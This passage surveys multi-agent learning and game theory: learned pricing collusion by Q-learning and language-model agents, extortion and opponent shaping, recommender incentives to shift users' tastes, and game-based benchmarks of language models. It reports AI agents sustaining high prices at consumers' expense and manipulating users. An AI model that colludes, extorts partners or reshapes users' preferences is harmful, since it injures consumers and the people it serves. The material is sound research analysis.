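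The result is sensitive to payoffs that the players do not receive in either equilibrium. With the earlier Stag Hunt payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, noisy learners spend equal time in each equilibrium, and α-Rank also gives the two equal weight.

These are also long-run results, and training may stop too early for them to apply. With $\beta = 10$, a player in a stag hunt makes a mistake about once in 22,000 revisions, and a player in a hare hunt about once in 485 million. Agents that begin by hunting stag may still be doing so at the end of training, especially if they explore less over time.

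Garrido-Merchán argues that the bias towards the safer equilibrium comes from the learning rule, so a larger network or more data will not remove it. Developers can counter the bias by making agents lenient, so that they give less weight to some of the low rewards caused by a partner's mistakes. A lenient stag hunter gives less weight to the times its partner failed to turn up, so it is more likely to keep hunting stag.

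## Incentives when the other agents adapt

The learning rules above improve an agent's response to the others' current behaviour. But an agent's behaviour also affects what the others do next, because their strategies may respond to it and they may learn from it. When these effects matter, the payoffs of a single round are not enough to determine which behaviour is best for the agent.

### The same table with different partners

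In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in any single round. Suppose that the game repeats and the partner plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. As Garrido-Merchán points out, this leaves an ordinary decision problem with two states, because all that matters is whether tit-for-tat is about to cooperate or defect. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection earn the same as they do against grim trigger, but alternating between the two is now also worth considering:

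| Plan against tit-for-tat | Total payoff | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | $3/(1-\gamma)$ | 3.75 | 30 |
| Always defect | $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 4.25 | 13 |
| Alternate, defecting first | $4/(1-\gamma^2)$ | 4.17 | 21.05 |

At $\gamma = 1/3$, all three plans are worth 4.5. Above that, permanent cooperation is best, and below it, permanent defection is best.

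The two thresholds coincide only because of these payoffs. Garrido-Merchán uses a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4. Permanent defection then stops outperforming cooperation at 1/2, but alternating outperforms it until 2/3. Between those values, tit-for-tat is not a best response to itself.

Against a partner that always cooperates, defecting yields a higher return than cooperating at every discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 40 for defecting and 30 for cooperating. The payoff table is the same as before, and only the partner's policy has changed.

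### What the folk theorem leaves open

Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any achievable average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibria in 1986. It assumes that the players see one another's moves and share a random signal, and that the set of such payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

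In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, either player can hold the other to a payoff of 1 per round by defecting. In one equilibrium for patient players, player 1 defects in three rounds out of five while player 2 always cooperates, which gives them averages of 3.6 and 1.2. Player 2 accepts this because refusing would lead to permanent defection and a payoff of only 1 per round. Across the equilibria the theorem covers, player 1's average can be anything from just above 1 to just below 3.67.

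The theorem therefore rules out very few outcomes, so predicting what the agents will do also requires knowing how they are designed. Cooperation requires some memory, although Garrido-Merchán notes that one bit is enough. The discount factor matters as much. If agents defect at $\gamma = 0.2$ and cooperate at $\gamma = 0.5$, the change may be due to $\gamma$ crossing the threshold of 1/3 rather than to the learning algorithm.

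### Pricing algorithms

Pricing software is the most closely studied case of agents that might learn to cooperate at others' expense. Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, but there may be no agreement to find if each firm's software learns by itself that high prices are profitable.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms that sell similar products and simultaneously choose among 15 prices each period. Each firm used Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network. It remembered only the last period's two prices, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations.

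With a production cost of 1, the Nash equilibrium price for a single period is about 1.47, and the price that maximises the firms' joint profit is about 1.92. If the firms could choose only these two prices, their demand formula would give the following profits:

| | High price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| Competitive price | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

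This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the single-period table predicts competitive prices. Calvano and colleagues measured how far the algorithms departed from that prediction with the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the profit at the joint maximum. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. The average gain was between 70% and 90% throughout. In the experiment that they examined most closely it was 85%, which corresponds to a profit of 0.32 per firm instead of 0.22. With three firms the gain fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

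To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for a single period and then let it return to its learned policy. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both firms returned to their earlier prices after five to seven periods. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of sessions and typically reduced the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3–4%.

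Firms that cared less about the future also gained less, as repeated-game theory predicts. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and it was also small for algorithms with no memory. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude in the economist's sense, which requires rewards and punishments that make undercutting unprofitable.

### Do the algorithms punish deviation?

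Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, then switched learning off and examined the policies. They reproduced the main observation, finding a one-period price cut unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But rivals reacted in much the same way to a price increase, cutting their own prices in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final price or cycle of prices. Prices in these pairs would return there after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut does not show that the policies are designed to deter cheating.

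Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both firms lowered their prices further before raising them again, which the researchers thought unlikely in a system drifting mechanically back to rest. This argument is weak for a policy stored as a table, because its path back need not be direct. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a real punishment strategy may also react to price rises.

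If the rival's policy is fixed, dynamic programming can find the exact best response to it. That response earned 17.5% more on average than the learned policy, and only one pair of firms were already playing best responses to each other. A firm could therefore profit by undercutting if it planned several periods ahead.

Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier test considered only one price change at a time, followed by a return to the learned policy. They may be wrong, since the 2020 paper describes a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy. The two studies also trained their agents differently. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best deviation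 was still 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to settle the disagreement.

The policies also worked badly with unfamiliar partners. When the researchers matched frozen agents from different runs, a price index (0 at the competitive level, 1 at the joint maximum) fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Against a partner that played grim trigger and began by cooperating, 77% of agents undercut it within four periods and then faced competitive prices permanently. Agents that had learned to respect threats of retaliation in general would not have undercut it.

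Q-learning algorithms can, however, learn to punish deviations. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learner that settled on punishing a deviation for exactly one period, which was enough to make deviating unprofitable. A high price alone does not show whether an algorithm has learned to do this.

### High prices from incomplete learning

A firm may also keep its price high because it has never learned that a lower one would be more profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared algorithms that learn only from the price they charged with algorithms that also work out what other prices would have earned. In the paper's simple market, algorithms that learned only from the price they charged could end up close to the monopoly price, while those that also considered other prices could reach competitive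 prices.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how learning agents can keep cooperating without the threat of punishment. Suppose two agents without memory each estimate that cooperation earns 3 and defection earns 1, because the last time they defected, they did so together. Both cooperate, receive 3 and leave their estimate for defection unchanged. They could continue forever, although either would earn 4 by defecting alone. An agent that also calculated what defection would have earned would immediately find that it was 4 and switch. Banchio and Mantegazza develop a theory of such episodes in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). They find that the agents' estimates become coupled when each agent updates only its estimate for the action it took, and that this coupling can sustain high prices without punishment.

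More exploration should break the pattern, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. The algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied were also slow to learn. With moderate settings, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if each period lasts five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. Firms could train their software in simulation first, but the results with unfamiliar partners suggest that much of what it learned would not carry over.

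### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without either threats or poor optimisation. A regulator therefore can't rely on banning threats and waiting for the algorithms to improve. In their basic market, production is free, prices can be at most 1, and the cheaper seller serves all the demand. One seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm, and the other draws its price from a fixed distribution, whatever its rival does.

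Suppose the second seller's price is at least $p$ with probability $0.37/p$, for every $p$ between 0.37 and 1. If the learner charges any price $p$ in that range, it earns $p$ whenever it is cheaper, which averages 0.37. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then makes 37% of the sales at almost 1 each. The second seller makes the remaining 63% at an average price of about 0.58, so it also earns 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, whereas competition would bring the price close to zero.

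The second seller cannot threaten anyone, because it never reacts to the other seller's prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if the learner has no swap regret, there is a fixed distribution of prices for the second seller that makes the pair of algorithms an equilibrium in the game of choosing algorithms, so neither seller gains by switching to any other algorithm. But if both sellers used algorithms with no swap regret, prices would fall to the competitive level. Whether an algorithm leads to high prices can therefore depend on the other seller's algorithm, so inspecting only one seller's software could miss the problem.

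### Evidence from petrol stations

In a 2024 paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied the spread of pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that adoption raised margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had just predicted demand better, stations without a local rival should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted the software.

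We would expect this if the algorithms' effect on each other raised prices. But the researchers had to infer when each station adopted the software from changes in its pricing, and price data do not reveal the policies behind them. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that the software, Pricecast Fuel, relies on deep neural networks. Results for small Q-tables may therefore not apply to it. The evidence supports concern about prices more strongly than it supports any of the explanations above.

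### Pricing by language models

Language models can reason about a rival's reaction without hundreds of thousands of trials. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in the same market, the outcome depends heavily on how a firm deploys the model. In one set-up, the model read the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every period. Two such agents kept prices so high that consumers received only 15% of the gains from trade. In another, the model read summaries of its own results and revised a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 periods. Competition between two of these agents pushed prices down until consumers received 95%.

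The researchers then changed one feature at a time, in a market where the two products differ. Replacing a single price with a distribution made little difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the history with a summary, roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. The information matters because an agent that cannot see a rival's reaction has trouble responding to or anticipating it. In high-price runs, agents that saw the raw history often wrote that they were turning down a profitable undercut because it could lower the rival's future prices. These notes may not reflect how the model chose.

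When Bichler and colleagues combined the two designs, prices did not simply fall in between. In one run, an agent that set a price each period stayed at the maximum for the final 100 periods. Its rival matched it in two thirds of those periods, undercut it by one step in the rest, and took 66% of the profit. The researchers do not call this an equilibrium, because they did not test whether either agent could have earned more against the other's policy.

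In experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical, patient agents sustained high prices. Differences between the agents generally made high prices harder to sustain. A difference in model size was an exception, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1 and confirmed an earlier finding that prompt wording affects prices. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the agents for expected damages brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that priced at random lowered them most. The agents still respond to payoffs, but a payoff table would not have predicted which deployments kept prices high.

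### Steering an agent that learns

An agent can exploit the fact that its partner adapts. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that fix the relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. As an example, take a strategy that cooperates with the following probabilities:

| Last round | Probability of cooperating |
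|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| It cooperated, the partner defected | 0.3 |
| It defected, the partner cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoff of the player who uses this strategy always exceeds 1 by twice as much as its partner's does. If the partner cooperates in a share $c$ of rounds, it averages $1 + 8c/7$ per round, so it does best by cooperating every time. It then averages 2.14, and the extorting player averages 3.29. A partner that learns by improving its own payoff will therefore learn to cooperate with a player that exploits it.

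This strategy is fixed in advance. Opponent shaping is the more general idea of choosing behaviour for its effect on what another agent will learn, and an agent can learn to do it. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of two agents' policies. An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats $\theta_2$ as fixed and changes its own parameters in the direction that raises its value:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

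where $\delta$ is the step size. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that two such learners end up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they can see what both did in the last round.

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that the other is about to take its own gradient step, of size $\eta$, and takes account of how its own parameters affect that step. To a first approximation, this adds one term:

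$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \delta\eta \left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2.$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much agent 1 benefits from changes in agent 2's policy, and $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns.

A small example shows what the extra term does. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns 1, plus 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Agent 1 copies agent 2's last move with probability $x$ and otherwise defects, so it cooperates in a share $xy$ of rounds. Their average payoffs are

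$$V_1 = 1 + 3y - xy, \qquad V_2 = 1 + 3xy - y.$$

The ordinary gradient for $x$ is $-y$. Copying lowers agent 1's payoff if $y$ stays the same, so an ordinary learner stops copying. But agent 2's gradient is $3x - 1$, so it learns to cooperate if agent 1 copies it more than a third of the time. LOLA's extra term is $\eta \times (3 - x) \times 3$. With $x = y = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the ordinary gradient is −0.5 and the extra term is 0.75, so a LOLA agent learns to copy more often.

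Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two ordinary learners averaged close to −2 per round. Two LOLA agents playing the same game, each still pursuing only its own reward, averaged close to −1 and mostly learned to play tit-for-tat.

LOLA has two weaknesses. In its basic form, it needs the other agent's parameters and gradients, which Badjatiya and colleagues compare to having the opponent's private information. It also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

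Later methods reduce this dependence. In 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues published learning-aware policy gradients, a method that treats a long series of games, during which the other agent keeps updating its policy, as a single episode. The learning-aware agent reads the whole history and learns from its total reward, which includes any benefit from having taught the other agent something. The method needs neither second derivatives nor access to the other agent's parameters.

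In 2026, Marissa Weis and colleagues removed the explicit learning rule for the partner as well. They trained sequence models against a varied set of partners, and the models learned to identify their partner during an episode and respond well. This adaptability made them vulnerable to extortion, as in the Press and Dyson example. When two such agents each tried to shape the other, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate.

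These results depend on how the agents are trained. Agents that meet only one kind of partner have little reason to learn to identify partners, and an agent that shapes its partner's learning can extort a partner that only adapts. With opponent shaping, self-interested learning agents can come to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they may not share the benefit equally.

### A matrix of learning algorithms

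A defender of matrix games can reply that, if agents learn, each row should be a learning algorithm and each cell should contain what two algorithms earn when they learn together. In the early 2000s, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz defined a learning equilibrium in this way, as a set of learning algorithms, one per player, such that no player gains by switching to another, whichever game in a given class they turn out to be playing.

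They also proved that efficient learning equilibria exist for repeated games in which players can observe one another's actions and payoffs. Roughly, the players first try the combinations of actions to discover the payoffs, then play an equilibrium of that game. Anyone who departs from this procedure is punished, so departing becomes unprofitable after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. When players cannot see one another's payoffs, such an equilibrium need not exist.

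To see what the new matrix adds, consider three algorithms for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One always plays tit-for-tat, and another always uses the extortion strategy above. The third is an ordinary learner that finds the best response to a partner that never changes, but ends up defecting against another learner. Their long-run average payoffs are:

| | Tit-for-tat | Learner | Extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
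| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Learner | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 2.14, 3.29 |
| Extortion | 1, 1 | 3.29, 2.14 | 1, 1 |

Two players using tit-for-tat are in equilibrium. A learner and an extorter are also in equilibrium, because the learner would get only 1 by switching to either alternative. Two learners are not in equilibrium, since either could earn 3 by switching to tit-for-tat or 3.29 by switching to extortion. The matrix therefore includes incentives that are absent from the single-round table, and the reply is correct in principle.

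This matrix lacks the simplicity that made the original table useful. As with any empirical game, the analyst has to choose the rows and work out the cells. The entries may also change with the starting policies, the learning rates and the length of training. For example, if payoffs during learning counted, the learner would earn less than 3 against tit-for-tat while it was still learning how to respond. The matrix again has several equilibria, so it does not establish whether the outcome will be cooperation or extortion.

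The players are now the developers, because a developer chooses the learning algorithm for an agent in training, perhaps only once, before knowing which algorithms it will meet. The matrix therefore describes the developers' incentives, and a separate analysis is needed to explain what each agent will learn to do under the algorithm chosen for it.

### Before and after the others adapt

Whether a deviation pays can depend on how long the others take to respond. Suppose a partner currently cooperates whatever happens, but learns, and switches to permanent defection after $n$ rounds of exploitation. A player that starts defecting earns 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round:

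$$\frac{4(1 - \gamma^n)}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} = \frac{4 - 3\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

Cooperation earns $3/(1-\gamma)$, so if the partner takes $n$ rounds to learn, cooperating is at least as good as exploiting it when $\gamma^n \geq 1/3$. With $n = 1$, this is the threshold for tit-for-tat. With $\gamma = 0.9$, exploitation earns less than cooperation if the partner learns within 10 rounds, and more if it takes longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cutoff is 109 rounds.

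The same calculation matters for pricing. The best deviation that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found raises profit by 17.5% against a rival that can react but no longer learns. Their agents used a discount factor of 0.95, at which profits 100 periods away count for only 0.6% of their face value. Rivals that need tens of thousands of periods to relearn will therefore do so far too late to affect such an agent's incentive. But if prices change every five minutes, 30,000 periods last about three and a half months, and the firm that owns the agent presumably cares what its rivals will charge by then.

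Exploitability and NashConv measure gains against frozen policies, so they can overstate or understate what an agent would gain by deviating when the others keep learning. Two unconditional cooperators count as exploitable, although exploiting them is a mistake if they learn fast enough. Two learners that always defect have a NashConv of zero, yet if one adopted the extortion strategy and the other kept exploring, the extorter's average reward would rise from 1 to 3.29. An analyst can detect such gains by introducing the deviation, letting the other agents continue training, and counting the rewards earned during that training.

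## Reading incentives from causal diagrams

A payoff table records the payoff from each combination of policies, but not what causes it. Two systems can have identical tables even if one benefits from changing its users and the other changes them only as a side effect. A causal diagram shows this difference by drawing the variables in a game as nodes and the influences between them as arrows.

### Nodes and arrows

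An influence diagram represents one agent's decision problem with three kinds of node. Chance nodes are variables that nobody chooses, such as the weather. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, and utility nodes are the payoffs it tries to maximise. An arrow from one variable into a chance or utility node means the first variable affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the first variable's value when it decides.

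*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended these diagrams to several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes. In its first example, Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks it. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

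### Which policies depend on which

One decision strategically relies on another if the agent making it needs to know the policy behind the other decision in order to choose well. Alice's decision to poison the tree relies on Bob's policy, because the tree is less likely to die if he calls a doctor. To test whether decision A relies on decision B, an analyst can use the diagram alone:

1. Follow the arrows forward from A to find the payoffs of A's agent that A can affect.
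2. Add a new node with an arrow into B, to represent the policy used at B.
3. Treat A, and everything its agent observes when making it, as known.
4. Look for an open route from the new node to one of those payoffs. If there is none, A does not rely on B.

A route may follow arrows in either direction. A known variable on the route closes it, unless two of the route's arrows meet head to head there. A variable where arrows meet this way closes the route unless it, or something it affects, is known. For example, rain and a sprinkler are unrelated until someone sees that the lawn is wet. After that, learning that it didn't rain makes the sprinkler a more likely cause.

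The only path from Alice's poisoning policy to Bob's payoff goes through the tree's sickness. Bob observes the sickness, which blocks the path, so he can choose his best policy without knowing hers. Alice's patio decision depends on Bob's policy because she must infer the tree's condition from a doctor's visit. Her poisoning decision depends on both Bob's policy and her patio policy. The analyst can therefore solve for the doctor decision first, then the patio decision, then the poisoning decision, although the patio decision is made last.

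A player who sees an opponent's move may still need to know the opponent's policy. If the player sees a bet but not the opponent's card, what they can infer about the card from the bet depends on that policy.

When decisions rely on each other in a loop, the analyst solves them as a group, then moves on to the groups that rely on them. Koller and Milch tested this on a game in which landowners along a new road choose what to build. Each owner sees what stands immediately to the north and cares about the neighbouring plots. Each decision relies only on the decisions for the plot across the road and the plot to the south, so the game splits into pairs. With four owners and three types of building, the full matrix has over $10^{27}$ cells. Solving the pairs in order, starting in the south, took about 1 hour and 21 minutes for 34 owners.

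The method saves nothing if all the decisions form a single loop. A game tree can also be more compact than a diagram when some lines of play end much earlier than others.

### A recommender and its user

Suppose a recommender shows a user either mild or extreme posts and earns 1 per click. The user decides how long to browse before seeing any posts. Mild posts leave the user's tastes unchanged, while extreme posts make them more extreme, which is bad for the user. The payoffs, with the recommender's first, are:

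| | Long session | Short session |
|---|---|---|
| Mild posts | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Extreme posts | 6, 0 | 3, 1 |

The recommender gets a higher payoff from extreme posts whatever the user does, so the user's best response is a short session. Extreme posts and a short session are the only equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 and 1, although mild posts and a long session would give 4 and 3.

At least two different systems fit this table:

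- In a taste-shifting system, extreme posts are popular only with users whose tastes have changed. A user with the original tastes would click on them 3 times in a long session and once in a short one, which is less often than on mild posts.
- In a clickbait system, extreme posts get 6 or 3 clicks from anyone, whatever their tastes.

Both diagrams have arrows from posts to tastes, from posts and session length to clicks, and from tastes and session length to the user's payoff. The taste-shifting system's diagram adds an arrow from tastes to clicks.

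In either diagram, the graph test finds that each decision may rely on the other. With these payoffs, however, the recommender prefers extreme posts whatever the user's policy is. The test shows only that the user's policy would matter to the recommender's choice for some payoffs.

If we add an arrow from posts to session length, the user sees the posts before deciding how long to stay. The user's decision no longer relies on the recommender's policy, so the analyst can solve it first. The user chooses a long session after mild posts and a short one after extreme posts. Mild posts then earn the recommender 4 clicks and extreme posts earn it 3, so it shows mild posts. A matrix can represent this new game too, but it needs four columns, one for each of the user's plans.

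### Incentives to control and to respond

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used influence diagrams to define four concepts for an agent that makes a single decision. Each has a graph test, which the analyst applies after deleting the arrows from observations that cannot help the agent:

| Concept | Question about a variable X | Graph test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it observed X first? | With an arrow added from X to the decision, X is an observation that can help |
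| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy respond to changes in X? | Arrows lead from X to the decision |
| Value of control | Would the agent do better if it could set X? | Arrows lead from X to the agent's utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the agent's influence on X affect its utility? | Arrows lead from the decision through X to the agent's utility |

A response incentive can exist even for a variable that the agent never observes. In one example, a university's software predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Applicants' race affects which school they attended, and the school affects their grades, while gender has no effect on grades. The software therefore has an incentive to respond to race but not to gender. Withholding the name of the school removes the incentive to respond to race.

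To define an instrumental control incentive, Everitt and colleagues ask what would happen if X took the value it would have had under a different decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. There is an incentive if, given what the agent observes, this changes its expected utility under every optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

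We can apply this to the recommender by fixing the user's policy at a short session. In both systems, the recommender shows extreme posts and gets 3 clicks. If those posts had instead left the user's tastes as mild posts would have, they would get 1 click in the taste-shifting system and still 3 in the clickbait system, so only the taste-shifting recommender has an incentive to control tastes. The clickbait recommender changes tastes just as much, and its user is just as badly off, so a system without this incentive can still be harmful.

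The difference determines which remedies work. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes. In the taste-shifting system, extreme posts would then earn 3 or 1, and mild posts 4 or 2. The recommender would switch to mild posts, the user would stay longer, and the outcome would improve to 4 clicks and a payoff of 3 for the user. In the clickbait system, the model would still predict 6 or 3 clicks for extreme posts, so nothing would change. A designer cannot tell from the payoff table whether the remedy will work.

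### Policies as nodes

The diagrams so far show how actions and outcomes affect each other, but not how agents choose their policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a node for the policy behind each decision and a node for the mechanism behind every other variable, such as how strongly posts affect tastes. An arrow from one of these nodes to a policy means that the agent choosing the policy takes into account what that node represents. These arrows can form loops, for example when two policies are best responses to each other. Hammond and colleagues call the extended diagram a mechanised game.

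This lets us distinguish an intervention that agents can adapt to from one they can't. Suppose a regulator forces the recommender to show mild posts. If the user doesn't know, the user still chooses a short session, and the payoffs are 2 and 2. If the user finds out before choosing a policy, the user chooses a long session, and the payoffs are 4 and 3. The secret version intervenes on the recommender's action, while the announced version intervenes on the recommender's policy node, which has an arrow to the user's policy.

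*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces usually is not.

The definition suggests an experiment for finding the arrows: change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, retrain, and see whether the policy changes. If an analyst prevented posts from affecting tastes and retrained both recommenders, the taste-shifting one would switch to mild posts, but the clickbait one would not.

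Kenton and colleagues also found a weakness in the proposed remedy. A model that predicts clicks may have learned from users whose tastes had already shifted. In the example, it could then predict 6 or 3 clicks for extreme posts, and the recommender would show them again. Everitt and colleagues had specified that the model must predict the original user's clicks, but their diagram looks the same whether or not the model does so. Kenton and colleagues write that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis" and conclude that the graph tests are trustworthy only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of variables other than decisions.

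A diagram can also leave out an agent. In actor-critic learning, an actor chooses actions using a critic's estimates of the reward for each action. If the diagram treats only the critic as an agent, whose sole aim is accuracy, the tests find no incentive to influence the environment, even though the combined system does try to influence it to obtain reward. An accurate diagram has two agents, so the single-agent tests do not apply to it. If the diagram treats the whole system as one agent, the tests do find the incentive.

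### How far to trust the diagram

Someone has to supply the graph. Everitt and colleagues note that many of the arrows follow from a system's design, which its developers know. How posts affect a user's tastes is much harder to establish. The choice of nodes can also affect the result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method of Kenton and colleagues can find an agent in a model with mechanism nodes but none in essentially the same model without them.

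A test for incentives is also conclusive only when it finds no suitable path, because then no choice of payoffs and probabilities could create the incentive. If it finds one, some choice could. The incentive may still be absent or negligible in the actual system, and the diagram does not measure its strength.

Most of these results assume optimal policies, and a partly trained agent may behave differently. Suppose tastes in the taste-shifting system take several weeks to change. In short sessions, extreme posts at first earn 1 click and mild posts earn 2, so a recommender that learns from each day's clicks may settle on mild posts and never discover that extreme ones would eventually earn 3. It would then not act on the incentive to shift tastes, even though the diagram correctly shows that incentive.

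The single-agent concepts need revision when there are several agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that information never harms a lone decision-maker but can harm a player if the others know the player has it. In Chicken, a driver who is known to see the other's move before choosing can expect the other not to swerve, and earns 1. If both drivers choose without seeing the other's move and each decide by tossing a coin, they average 2 each. Hammond and colleagues left extending the incentive tests to several agents for future work.

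The theorems of Kenton and colleagues also exclude agents that use their own policies to influence others' policies, as in opponent shaping. In the original recommender game, a recommender that could show the user its policy in advance would earn 4 instead of 3 by committing to mild posts. This incentive runs through the policy nodes, so a diagram with only actions and outcomes does not show it.

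Some recent work uses the diagrams to guide learning agents. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to compare three ways of coordinating learners: leaving them to organise themselves, sending signals to all of them, and intervening on a single agent before it chooses its strategy. The graphs show which agents' policies rely on which under each arrangement. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) applies influence diagrams to language-model agents. Testing whether a trained agent acts on the incentives in a diagram is a separate task, and would take retraining experiments like those Kenton and colleagues describe.

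## Matrix-game tests of language-model agents

Researchers now routinely test language models by describing a matrix game in a prompt and asking for a move. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists 2×2 games and rock-paper-scissors among the standard tests. These tests are quick to run, and game theory gives an answer to compare with the model's. But a model may cooperate because of the payoffs, a concern for others, or the wording of the prompt. The move alone doesn't show which, and a developer needs to know that to predict how the model will behave in a longer task.

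### One dilemma, several wordings

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, turned entries from a public database of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each based on one of six 2×2 games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The researchers ran each of 15 models against a copy of itself and counted a result as good if it gave the players the highest combined payoff. On average, 61% of results were good, but the rate varied widely between models and games:

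| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

The overall figure combines games that require different things of the players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good result requires both players to give up payoff, whereas in the Stag Hunt it requires only confidence in the partner. Gemini 3 Flash rarely cooperated in the first and usually did in the second, as a self-interested player that trusts its partner would. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

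The match between risks and games was also loose. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to sort the database, and it classified 604 of the 1,612 risks as involving strategic interaction and matched them with an average of three games each. The same risk can therefore appear as a Prisoner's Dilemma in one scenario and a Stag Hunt in another.

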